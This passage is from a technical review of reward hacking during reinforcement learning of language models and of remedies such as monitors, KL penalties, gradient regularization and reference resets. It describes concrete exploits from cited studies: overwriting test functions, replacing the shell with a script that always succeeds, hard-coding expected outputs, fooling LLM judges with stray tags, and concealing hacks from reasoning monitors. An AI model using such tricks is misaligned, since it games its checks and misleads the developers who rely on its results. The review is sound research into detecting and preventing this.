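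Before training, 0.09% of responses hacked the tests or tried to, which is about one response every four steps at 256 responses per step. The policy discovered the exploit within 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, it hacked on 79% of evaluation problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. The evaluation used different names for the test function, so the exploit did not depend on the name `run_tests`.

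Some replacement functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others contained incorrect tests that matched the policy's own wrong solution. To check whether the policy had misunderstood the function's purpose, Wong, Engels and Nanda tried a prompt explaining that the function raises an error when a test fails. With that prompt, the hacking rate was about 21%. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that the prompt's wording matters and that confusion can't explain all of the hacking.

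In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated their earlier experiment with ten seeds and longer runs. The model hacked on the standard problems in all ten runs.

### Penalising or removing detected hacks

Both studies tested ways to stop the hacking with a monitor, a program that flags suspicious responses. Training can then either subtract a penalty from a flagged response's reward or leave the response out of the update, which the researchers call screening.

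When the monitor in *Steering RL Training* identified every hack correctly, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. In practice, a developer who could identify every hack would probably fix the test harness instead.

With less accurate monitors, penalties can fail for a simple reason. A response earned 0.5 for valid code and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty cancelled the 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for hacking is

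$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.8 .$$

An honest but wrong program earns a reward of only 0.5, so hacking still yields more reward on problems the policy can't solve. One of the three runs with a 90%-accurate monitor ended with a high hacking rate. A larger penalty could remove this incentive, but it would also punish correct programs more heavily when the monitor flags them by mistake.

More realistic monitors gave mixed results. In the 2025 study, a penalty triggered by a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) reduced hacking to 0%. In the 2026 study, the model still hacked in most runs despite a penalty from a probe or an LLM judge. The results probably differ because the earlier probe was trained on examples of these particular test exploits, while the later study's standard probe was trained on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks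 from the same environment, it also suppressed hacking.

They also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. This matches the arithmetic experiments, where random errors did far less damage than errors the policy could learn to trigger.

Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, then removes it afterwards. The aim is for the model to associate hacking with the instruction. In *Steering RL Training*, the method gave only partial protection, and results varied widely between runs.

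### Hacking that stopped and came back

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) used a similar LeetCode environment and found that hacking could disappear early in training and then return. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and Llama-3.2-3B. Both models could overwrite the test function, but neither was prompted to.

During roughly the first ten steps, many responses included a new version of the test function. Most of these didn't help, because they contained real checks that the policy's own solution failed. Over the next 15 steps or so, the policy rewrote the tests less often and tried to solve the problems, but it rarely succeeded on medium and hard ones. From about step 25 it began rewriting the tests again, but now the new function only printed a message such as "All tests passed." This version always earned the full reward, and it soon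 dominated. The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models.

| | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate after training with test access | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| LeetCode problems solved after training with test access | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| LeetCode problems solved after training without test access | 15.2% | 6.8% |

The early behaviour that Wu and Tang describe as failed hacking may have come from the policy's habit of testing its code rather than an attempt to cheat. Their examples from step 5 look like ordinary tests that a programmer might write alongside a solution, with specific inputs and expected results. The environment happened to let those tests replace the real ones.

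They also suggest that the policy learned what acceptable output looks like during the period of honest attempts, and that this led to a better hack. The reward rule is a simpler explanation. A replacement test that only printed a message always earned the full reward, whereas one with real checks earned it only if the solution passed them. Training would therefore reinforce message-only tests whenever the policy wrote them, even if they were rare at first.

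### A policy that replaced the shell

Yudelson and Ivanov worked with much larger models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. They wanted to know what a model learns when no single exploit works everywhere. Their environments included bug fixes in real software projects and synthetic tasks that checked results in different ways. Only some of the tests were files that the policy could overwrite. The policy received no description of the exploits, although its training curriculum encouraged exploration.

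Each synthetic test was a command that returned an exit code of 0 only if the test succeeded. Both models eventually found a way to exploit this. In the most extreme version, they replaced `bash`, the shell program that runs commands, with a script that did nothing and always returned 0, so every test that relied on `bash` appeared to succeed.

The universal exploit did not become the main one. GPT-OSS most often overwrote the test code or data, or read the expected outputs and returned them. Kimi most often hard-coded the expected outputs. Yudelson and Ivanov think the universal exploit might have become the main one in a longer run, which is plausible because it worked on every synthetic task, but they did not test this.

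GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat before doing so, sometimes after an honest attempt had failed, but Kimi never announced its cheating. The trained models also hacked more often in environments they hadn't seen, especially coding ones. They usually tried one exploit and gave up if it didn't work, though, and they missed some openings that seemed obvious to the researchers. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks more than a general drive to seek reward.

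The researchers used no KL penalty and didn't run a comparison with one, so it is unclear how much its absence contributed. The result is also harder to interpret because GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens in a small fraction of responses towards the end of its run. They discarded that part of the run, but say that poor settings may have affected earlier checkpoints too.

### Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

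Developers have seen similar exploits in their own training environments. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) studied coding tasks in which the model could edit both the program and its tests. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, o3-mini first learned to tamper openly by rewriting grading scripts and overriding verification functions, among other methods. Under further optimisation pressure, it kept hacking at high rates while concealing this in its reasoning.

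MacDiarmid and colleagues (Anthropic, 2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained Claude models in coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models first learned about the exploits from synthetic documents or from the prompt. Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the exploits without that help. The experiment therefore differs from a production run in which the model finds the exploits unaided.

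Wong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview for an example of a model cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test datasets. This resembles special-casing because the test data contain the answers that determine the score.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that models which learned to hack tests later misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Yudelson and Ivanov ran the same evaluations and found almost none of this behaviour. The wider effect seems to depend on the model or the training method, and researchers don't yet know which details matter.

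Neither summary of the OpenAI and Anthropic work mentions a KL setting.

### Access to the tests

A policy can tamper with a test only if its code can access something that affects the result. All eight models in *Countdown-Code* could edit the test, but six learned to solve the puzzle instead.

Removing the access that makes tampering possible is still the most direct remedy. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is usually simpler than their method, which reduces the advantage assigned to responses whose internal activations resemble shortcut-taking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of AI agents in which stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

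Making the test files read-only may not be enough, because the policy can also exploit other programs that the harness relies on, as the replaced shell shows. It also doesn't stop special-casing, because the policy only needs to see the tests to do that. If developers can't block every way of tampering, they can compare the files before and after a response and penalise unauthorised changes. In *Countdown-Code*, where every hack requires editing a file, such a penalty kept hacking below 20% and still let the true reward improve.

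### When honest solutions rarely earn a reward

Policies hacked more readily when they could rarely solve the problems. As with the strings that fooled LLM judges, GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly when the other attempts fail. If one response in a group of 16 passes by hacking and the other 15 fail, the hack gets an advantage of about +3.9. If eight honest solutions also pass, all nine get only about +0.88 each.

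In *Kevin* (2025), developers trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors to replace existing code from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the code it was supposed to replace. The developers reasoned that training strongly reinforced these hacks because they were probably the only responses with a positive reward. They switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but it still rewrote only the easy operations and left the computationally demanding ones to PyTorch. They then gave no reward to any response that used PyTorch's operations.

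Wu and Tang tested the explanation more directly. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did return. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Because the limit reduced honest reward without changing the problems, this is strong evidence that a scarcity of honest reward contributes to the return to hacking.

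Wong and colleagues found the same tendency in Qwen3-4B:

| Training problems | Solved before training | Runs that learned to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | 10 of 10 |
| Easier | 49% | 6 of 10 |

A difference of four runs could be partly due to chance, but the runs on easier problems also began to hack about 70 steps later on average, a statistically significant delay. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems apparently did more than postpone the hacking.

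### Knowing about the exploit beforehand

*Countdown-Code* shows that fine-tuning a model on examples of hacking can make it hack later. The examples also affected which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to override the check after training on examples of o4-mini doing so, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained on no such examples, changed the target.

Describing an exploit to a model can be enough for the model to learn to use it during reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers told four models about three test exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic training documents, and all four learned to use them. Some prompts also prohibited the exploits, which delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

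Prohibitions had similarly limited value in other experiments. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a strong warning against cheating partway through training, the hacking rate fell briefly and then rose again. Khalifa and colleagues suppressed most hacking with a prompt that forbade changes to the test, but with their strictest wording, the model also stopped solving the puzzles.

Models don't need to be taught this exploit, though. Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B all replaced their test functions without being given examples or a description. They may have learned about such tricks in pre-training, but neither their developers nor the experimenters had deliberately taught them this one. Hacked examples and descriptions can make the policy more likely to produce an exploit, and training then reinforces it more strongly when honest solutions rarely earn reward.

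### KL settings in the open experiments

| Experiment | Result without a countermeasure | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | 2 of 8 models hacked after reinforcement learning alone | not disclosed |
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B hacked on 79% of evaluation problems | not disclosed |
| Wong and colleagues | 10 of 10 runs hacked on standard problems | present; main text gives no coefficient |
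| Wu and Tang | 99.9% and 78.9% hacking | β = 0.001 |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | both models hacked regularly | absent |

Test tampering can therefore become a policy's dominant behavior even with a KL penalty. Wu and Tang's runs show only that a very small penalty was too weak to prevent this. Even if their exploit had initially appeared in one in a million responses, a policy that always used it would have received a penalty of about 0.014, while the gap between passing and failing responses was at least 2 points after GRPO's rescaling.

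The starting rate of 0.09% in *Steering RL Training* allows a rough estimate of how strong a KL penalty would have to be. That rate is close to the one in 1,000 used in the earlier theoretical example, where the break-even β was at least 0.29 after GRPO's rescaling, about seven times the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*. The true threshold could be somewhat lower, because the 0.09% includes failed attempts.

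A smaller penalty might still have helped on problems the policy could already solve. Qwen3-4B initially solved about 20% of its training problems. If every problem matched that average, hacks would make up less than 1% of accepted responses at the penalised optimum. But all ten of Wong and colleagues' standard runs had a KL penalty, and hacks came to outnumber correct answers in every one. Many problems may have been too hard for the policy to solve, or the exploit may have spread from hard problems to easy ones, but we can't tell from the combined results which explanation is right.

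None of these experiments compared otherwise identical runs with and without a KL penalty, though the UK AI Security Institute has varied the penalty's coefficient, β, in a similar setting.

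## The same training runs with and without a KL penalty

Two experiments come close to testing the KL penalty directly, because they varied it while keeping the task, model and verifier the same. In coding tasks with exploitable tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that models learned to hack the tests at most of the penalty strengths it tried. In school mathematics, Ackermann and colleagues found that a penalty prevented one model from collapsing when a language model judged its answers, but hindered another model when a rule checked them.

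### Coding tasks at several penalty strengths

The institute, a British government body, published its experiment in March 2026. It trained two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems, and the test harness was open to three exploits: objects that compare as equal to anything, an early exit with a success code, and a configuration file that alters the test results. The system prompt described these exploits and prohibited them.

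The institute trained each of the four models with DAPO at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all of them learned to hack for most of these values. A further sweep on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model added β = 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the exploits. Lower values of β led to hacking sooner and more consistently.

In another six runs, the institute kept β at 0.02 and changed only an instruction at the end of the system prompt. Some versions encouraged hacking, and others forbade it or called it misaligned. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack in all six runs, and learned fastest when the prompt encouraged it.

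These runs are good evidence that a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 doesn't reliably prevent test exploits. They are weaker evidence about how much a penalty delays them, because the institute seems to have made only one run per setting and the runs were erratic. In one run, the larger Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero before the model learned to hack again.

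The one-prompt formula predicts the KL penalty's failure to prevent hacking. Passing the tests earned 4 points and a correct format earned 1. If every response has the right format, the gap between passing and failing is at least 2 after DAPO's rescaling. For an exploit that starts out in one in 1,000 responses, the penalty for always using it is 6.9β, which is 0.14 at β = 0.02 and 0.69 at β = 0.1. Even at β = 0.1, the penalty would outweigh the reward only if the exploit started out in fewer than about one in 485 million responses.

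The formula doesn't predict much delay either. By the time half of the responses use such an exploit, a penalty of 0.02 cancels at most about 7% of the push from the reward, and a penalty of 0.1 at most about 35%. Some of the delay at the lower coefficients could therefore be due to chance. The KL term may also slow training more than the formula suggests, because it acts on every token of a long response and not just on the choice to hack.

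The institute also reports, tentatively and from very few runs, that models which hacked mentioned the hack less often in their reasoning with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 than without one.

### Prompts that describe the exploits

The policy and the reference policy receive the same prompt, so a prompt that describes an exploit also makes the reference policy more likely to use it, which lowers the KL penalty for using it. If the description raises the exploit's starting frequency from one in a million to one in 100, the divergence from the reference policy of a policy that always hacks drops from 13.8 to 4.6 nats, and its penalty at β = 0.02 from 0.28 to 0.09.

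Both penalties are small compared with a reward gap of 2. At these coefficients, the description probably matters more because it gets the policy to try the exploit than because it lowers the KL penalty for hacking.

The institute's other runs support this. It fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. It then ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and no description of the exploits in the prompt, using two seeds per model. In a third set of runs, caused by a configuration mistake, the models had both the fine-tuning and the description in the prompt.

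| Source of the description | Olmo models | GPT-OSS models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, β from 0 to 0.02 | learned to hack at most values | learned to hack at most values |
| Documents only, β = 0 | learned to hack | did not learn to hack |
| Documents and prompt | learned to hack | learned to hack |

For the two GPT-OSS models, describing the exploits in the prompt mattered more than whether β was 0 or 0.02. They hacked with a KL penalty when the prompt described the exploits, but didn't hack without a penalty when they had only the documents. Fine-tuning on the documents did teach them about the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the fine-tuned models named the specific exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% before fine-tuning. But they rarely used the exploits unprompted, so training had few successful hacks to reinforce.

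More detail in the prompt did not always produce more hacking. The institute tried subtle hints, detailed English descriptions, and complete code, and the English descriptions led the larger Olmo model to hack most consistently.

Khalifa and colleagues varied the models' prior exposure to hacking more systematically in their number puzzle, though they did not vary β. They fine-tuned models on data with 10% and 20% hacks, as well as the 5% described earlier. Hacking began sooner with the larger shares. With these shares, it levelled off at roughly 45% to 52% in both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with about 19% and 40% at the smallest share. In Llama-3.2-3B, the larger shares changed only how quickly hacking emerged.

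An exploit doesn't need a description to take over, however, as the overwritten tests in *Steering RL Training* showed.

### The same mathematics problems with a rule and with a judge

Ackermann and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. In one set of runs, a rule compared the final answer with the stored one. In the other, the judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same model as the larger policy before training. It received the problem, the correct answer and the whole response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5.

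For each verifier, they trained with no penalty, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, and with gradient regularization (an alternative explained below), then measured accuracy on held-out problems. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
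| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

In the last column, training against the judge without a penalty almost destroyed the larger model's accuracy, while the same training with a KL penalty raised it by 18 points. This is the strongest published comparison in favor of the penalty on a task with verifiable answers. But the figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come without a seed count, which suggests one run per setting. Results from training against a judge have varied widely between seeds in other experiments, so the average difference over repeated runs might be much smaller.

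Some of the fall to 1.9% could also come from how accuracy was measured. The prompt told the model to put its answer inside particular tags. In the smaller model's runs, the policy learned to fool the judge with many brackets and invented HTML tags. If the larger model did the same, the accuracy test may have missed some correct answers.

The smaller model's average accuracy with the judge was 3.5 points higher when training included a KL penalty, but with three seeds and standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.8 points, chance could explain the difference. The training curves are more informative than the final scores. Without the penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, whereas the two stayed much closer when the penalty was used. The penalty seems to have limited the exploit but also slowed the learning of correct answers.

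True accuracy peaked early, so a developer who tracked it could have stopped the unpenalised run before most of the damage. This recalls Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. But stopping early requires a second check that is more reliable than the judge, and a developer who can run a rule-based check on every response has little reason to use a judge.

Even with a KL penalty, both models scored lower with the judge than with the rule, by 20 points for the smaller model and 17 for the larger. The judge's ordinary mistakes may account for some of this gap, and exploits that the penalty only partly suppressed may account for the rest.

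Ackermann and colleagues also trained the smaller model against two stronger judges, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Without any regularization, the model needed a stronger judge to reach the accuracy it achieved with gradient regularization and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

### What the penalty cost when a rule checked the answers

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. That drop is large compared with the variation between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the larger model, the difference was only half a point.

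The one-prompt formula doesn't predict this loss. A correct answer earned 2 points, and the Dr. GRPO variant used here does not rescale that reward. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by $e^{40}$, so the model would almost always answer correctly on any problem it could solve. The penalty must have hurt performance before training reached the optimum, by slowing training or by limiting changes that would have helped across many problems.

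The smaller model also had more to learn. Its initial accuracy of 3.0% probably reflects trouble with the required format as well as weak arithmetic. Learning a new format would make a policy diverge from its reference on many tokens in every response, even if its arithmetic stayed the same. This could explain why the penalty hurt the smaller model and not the larger one, but nobody has tested it.

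Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs but took a conservative value from their experiments with learned reward models. A smaller β might therefore have had less of a downside, but it might also have given less protection against exploitation of the judge.

### When format was worth more than correctness

The reward in these runs had several parts:

| What earned the reward | Maximum points |
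|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 |
| Answer is a whole number | 0.5 |
| Exact format, including spaces and line breaks | 1 |
| Right format, ignoring spaces and line breaks | 1 |
| Matching tags | 0.5 |

A wrong answer could earn 3 points for its format alone, while a correct answer with several formatting faults could earn less. Learning the format is also much easier than learning to solve the problems. Without regularization, the smaller model earned close to the maximum format reward. With gradient regularization, it followed the format slightly less closely but reached higher accuracy.

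Ackermann and colleagues describe this as a kind of reward hacking, though they note that neither part of the reward is hackable on its own. It isn't an exploit by this report's definition, because the format checks correctly rewarded good formatting and no wrong answer passed as correct. The problem was how the parts were weighted. A KL penalty is a poor remedy because it hinders learning the answers as well as the format. Giving fewer points for format would address the cause directly.

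They make a similar claim about an experiment on MATH that compared gradient regularization with no regularization but included no run with a KL penalty. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000. With gradient regularization, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. They conclude that the unregularized policy hacked the reward by concentrating on easy questions. The figures only partly support this, because accuracy on the easiest group rose by less than a point and accuracy on the next easiest fell from 76.2% to 73.9%. A general decline late in training would produce much the same pattern.

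### Gradient regularization

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far. Gradient regularization instead discourages it from settling where a small change in its parameters would greatly change the reward. In terms of the objective $J$ from before, without its KL term, training maximises

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2 ,$$

where γ sets the strength of the regularization. Calculating the gradient of the second term exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it. Let $L=-J$ be the loss that training minimises. Each update then has four steps:

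1. Sample responses, score them and compute the gradient $g_1=\nabla L(\theta)$.
2. Move the parameters a very small distance to $\theta'=\theta+\varepsilon g_1$, which makes the loss slightly worse.
3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ at $\theta'$, using the same responses and scores.
4. Return to θ and update the model with $g_1+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2-g_1)$.

The correction depends on the difference between $g_1$ and $g_2$, so it is close to zero where the reward surface is nearly flat or has a constant slope. Where the slope changes quickly, the correction steers training towards flatter regions. In the mathematics runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so apart from clipping the formula reduces to $g_2$, the gradient at slightly worse parameters.

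The argument for this method is that an exploit often sits on a sharp peak in the proxy reward. If adding a few brackets raises a score from 1 to 5, the reward has changed abruptly while the quality of the answer has not. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such peaks make a reward model less accurate. In their judge runs with the smaller model, the gradient also grew when the hacking began.

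Gradient regularization looks promising, with the highest accuracy in all four columns of the table. But it trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the other runs used 3 × 10⁻⁶. Ackermann and colleagues tried both rates with gradient regularization and with no regularization, but they don't report doing so with the KL penalty on these tasks. Gradient regularization's lead over the KL penalty could therefore be partly due to tuning. The comparison between no penalty and the KL penalty doesn't have this problem, because both used the same rate.

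The proof assumes that responses vary continuously and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar ones. Neither fits mathematics well, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a flat peak where the measured reward is high but the true reward is low. They haven't seen this happen, but exploits from earlier in this report might be examples. Once a policy writes "Thought Process:" or overwrites its tests on every problem, and the verifier always accepts it, the gradient is zero. Gradient regularization might slow the approach to such a state, but it would not move the policy out of it.

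### Moving the reference policy

Another alternative keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. These reference resets let the policy move a long way in total while limiting how far it moves in each round. If training reaches the optimum in every round, the policy after round $k$ is

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta}.$$

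Training for k rounds with a KL coefficient of β, resetting the reference model to the current policy after each round, has the same optimum as a single round with a coefficient of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.06, so in theory resets have no advantage over a weaker penalty.

In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found that they did. They used a learned reward model to train four models to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model to judge the summaries. The score below is how often the larger reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

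| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On Pythia 1B, resets worked better than either a weaker fixed penalty or one that weakened during training. The runs with and without resets reached similar proxy rewards, but those with resets scored higher on the larger reward model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to long training within each round, which leads to flatter regions. Whatever the reason, the result shows that what a penalised policy learns depends on the training path as well as the optimum, which limits how far the one-prompt formula can be trusted.

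The mathematics experiments did not include resets, which are risky when the verifier can be exploited. If an exploit grows from 0.1% to 10% of responses before a reset, the new reference model produces it at the higher rate, and the KL divergence of a policy that always uses it falls from 6.9 to 2.3 nats. After the reset, the penalty also makes the exploit harder to train away.

### Exploits that grew with a penalty in place

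The institute's runs add to earlier cases in which an exploit spread despite an active KL penalty:

| Experiment | Exploit | β |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | overwritten tests | 0.001 |
| UK AI Security Institute | three test exploits | 0.005 and 0.02 |
| Zhao and colleagues | an opening phrase in place of a solution | 0.01 at first, then rising |
| Wong and colleagues | overwritten tests | present, value not in the main text |

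A KL penalty is not enough by itself to prevent exploitation. But the stated starting coefficients in the failed runs were at most 0.02, half of what *DeepSeekMath* used, so these runs provide little evidence about stronger penalties. The successful judge run used 0.05, although the difference between 0.02 and 0.05 is too small to explain the different outcomes by itself.

### Why the penalty helped with the judge and not with the tests

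The difference in reward between hacking and solving the problems honestly probably explains more. The institute removed problems that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on its first try, so the institute's much smaller models can rarely have earned the reward honestly, while a working exploit always earned it. On GSM8K, the larger policy already solved 37.5% of the problems and could learn to solve most of them, so the exploit could add less reward.

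The earlier calculation that gives the policy one choice for all prompts can put rough numbers on this. It predicts that an exploit stays below half of the responses if its average reward exceeds that of honest attempts by less than $\beta\ln(1/f)$:

| | Starts at 1 in 1,000 | Starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs, β = 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Coding runs, β = 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

In the judge runs, correctness was worth up to 2 points, so each step on the judge's scale was worth half a point if a score of 1 earned nothing and a score of 5 earned the full 2. The penalty could hold back an exploit with a starting probability of one in 1,000 if its average advantage over honest work was less than about 0.7 of a step. For an exploit that started at one in a million, the limit was about 1.4 steps. The advantage could plausibly stay that small for a policy that solves most problems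 honestly. In the coding runs, the advantage was at least 2 after rescaling wherever honest solutions failed, far above either limit.

Wu and Tang's experiments support part of this explanation, because their models returned to hacking sooner when honest solutions earned less reward. But Wu and Tang kept β at 0.001, so they didn't test whether a penalty works better when honest reward is plentiful.

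How often the exploits appeared before training should widen the difference, since the institute's prompts described the exploits and the mathematics prompts did not. A response full of brackets and invented tags may also have been very unlikely under the reference policy, because it takes many unusual tokens in a row. The institute's runs with and without descriptions show that prior information matters for some models. Neither set of results includes how often the untrained policy produced the exploit that later spread, so the size of this effect is unknown.

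The type of verifier may matter too. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a working exploit earns the whole reward at once. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 can reward small steps towards an exploit, such as one extra tag and then another. A KL penalty could stop that drift once the next step would increase the penalty more than the reward. The collapse against Zhao and colleagues' accept-or-reject judge fits this idea, but that run also had a smaller β and a much shorter exploit.

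Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 model to follow instructions using learned reward models, which also give graded scores. They measured how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. A tuned KL penalty raised this rate at every size, from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, 21.7% to 27.6% for the next, and 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. The penalty has therefore helped most consistently with learned reward models, the setting it came from.

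The two experiments differ in all of these respects, so we can't tell which one decided the outcome. Researchers could start to separate them by running the judge experiment at several values of β, and the coding experiment with easier problems and no description of the exploits.
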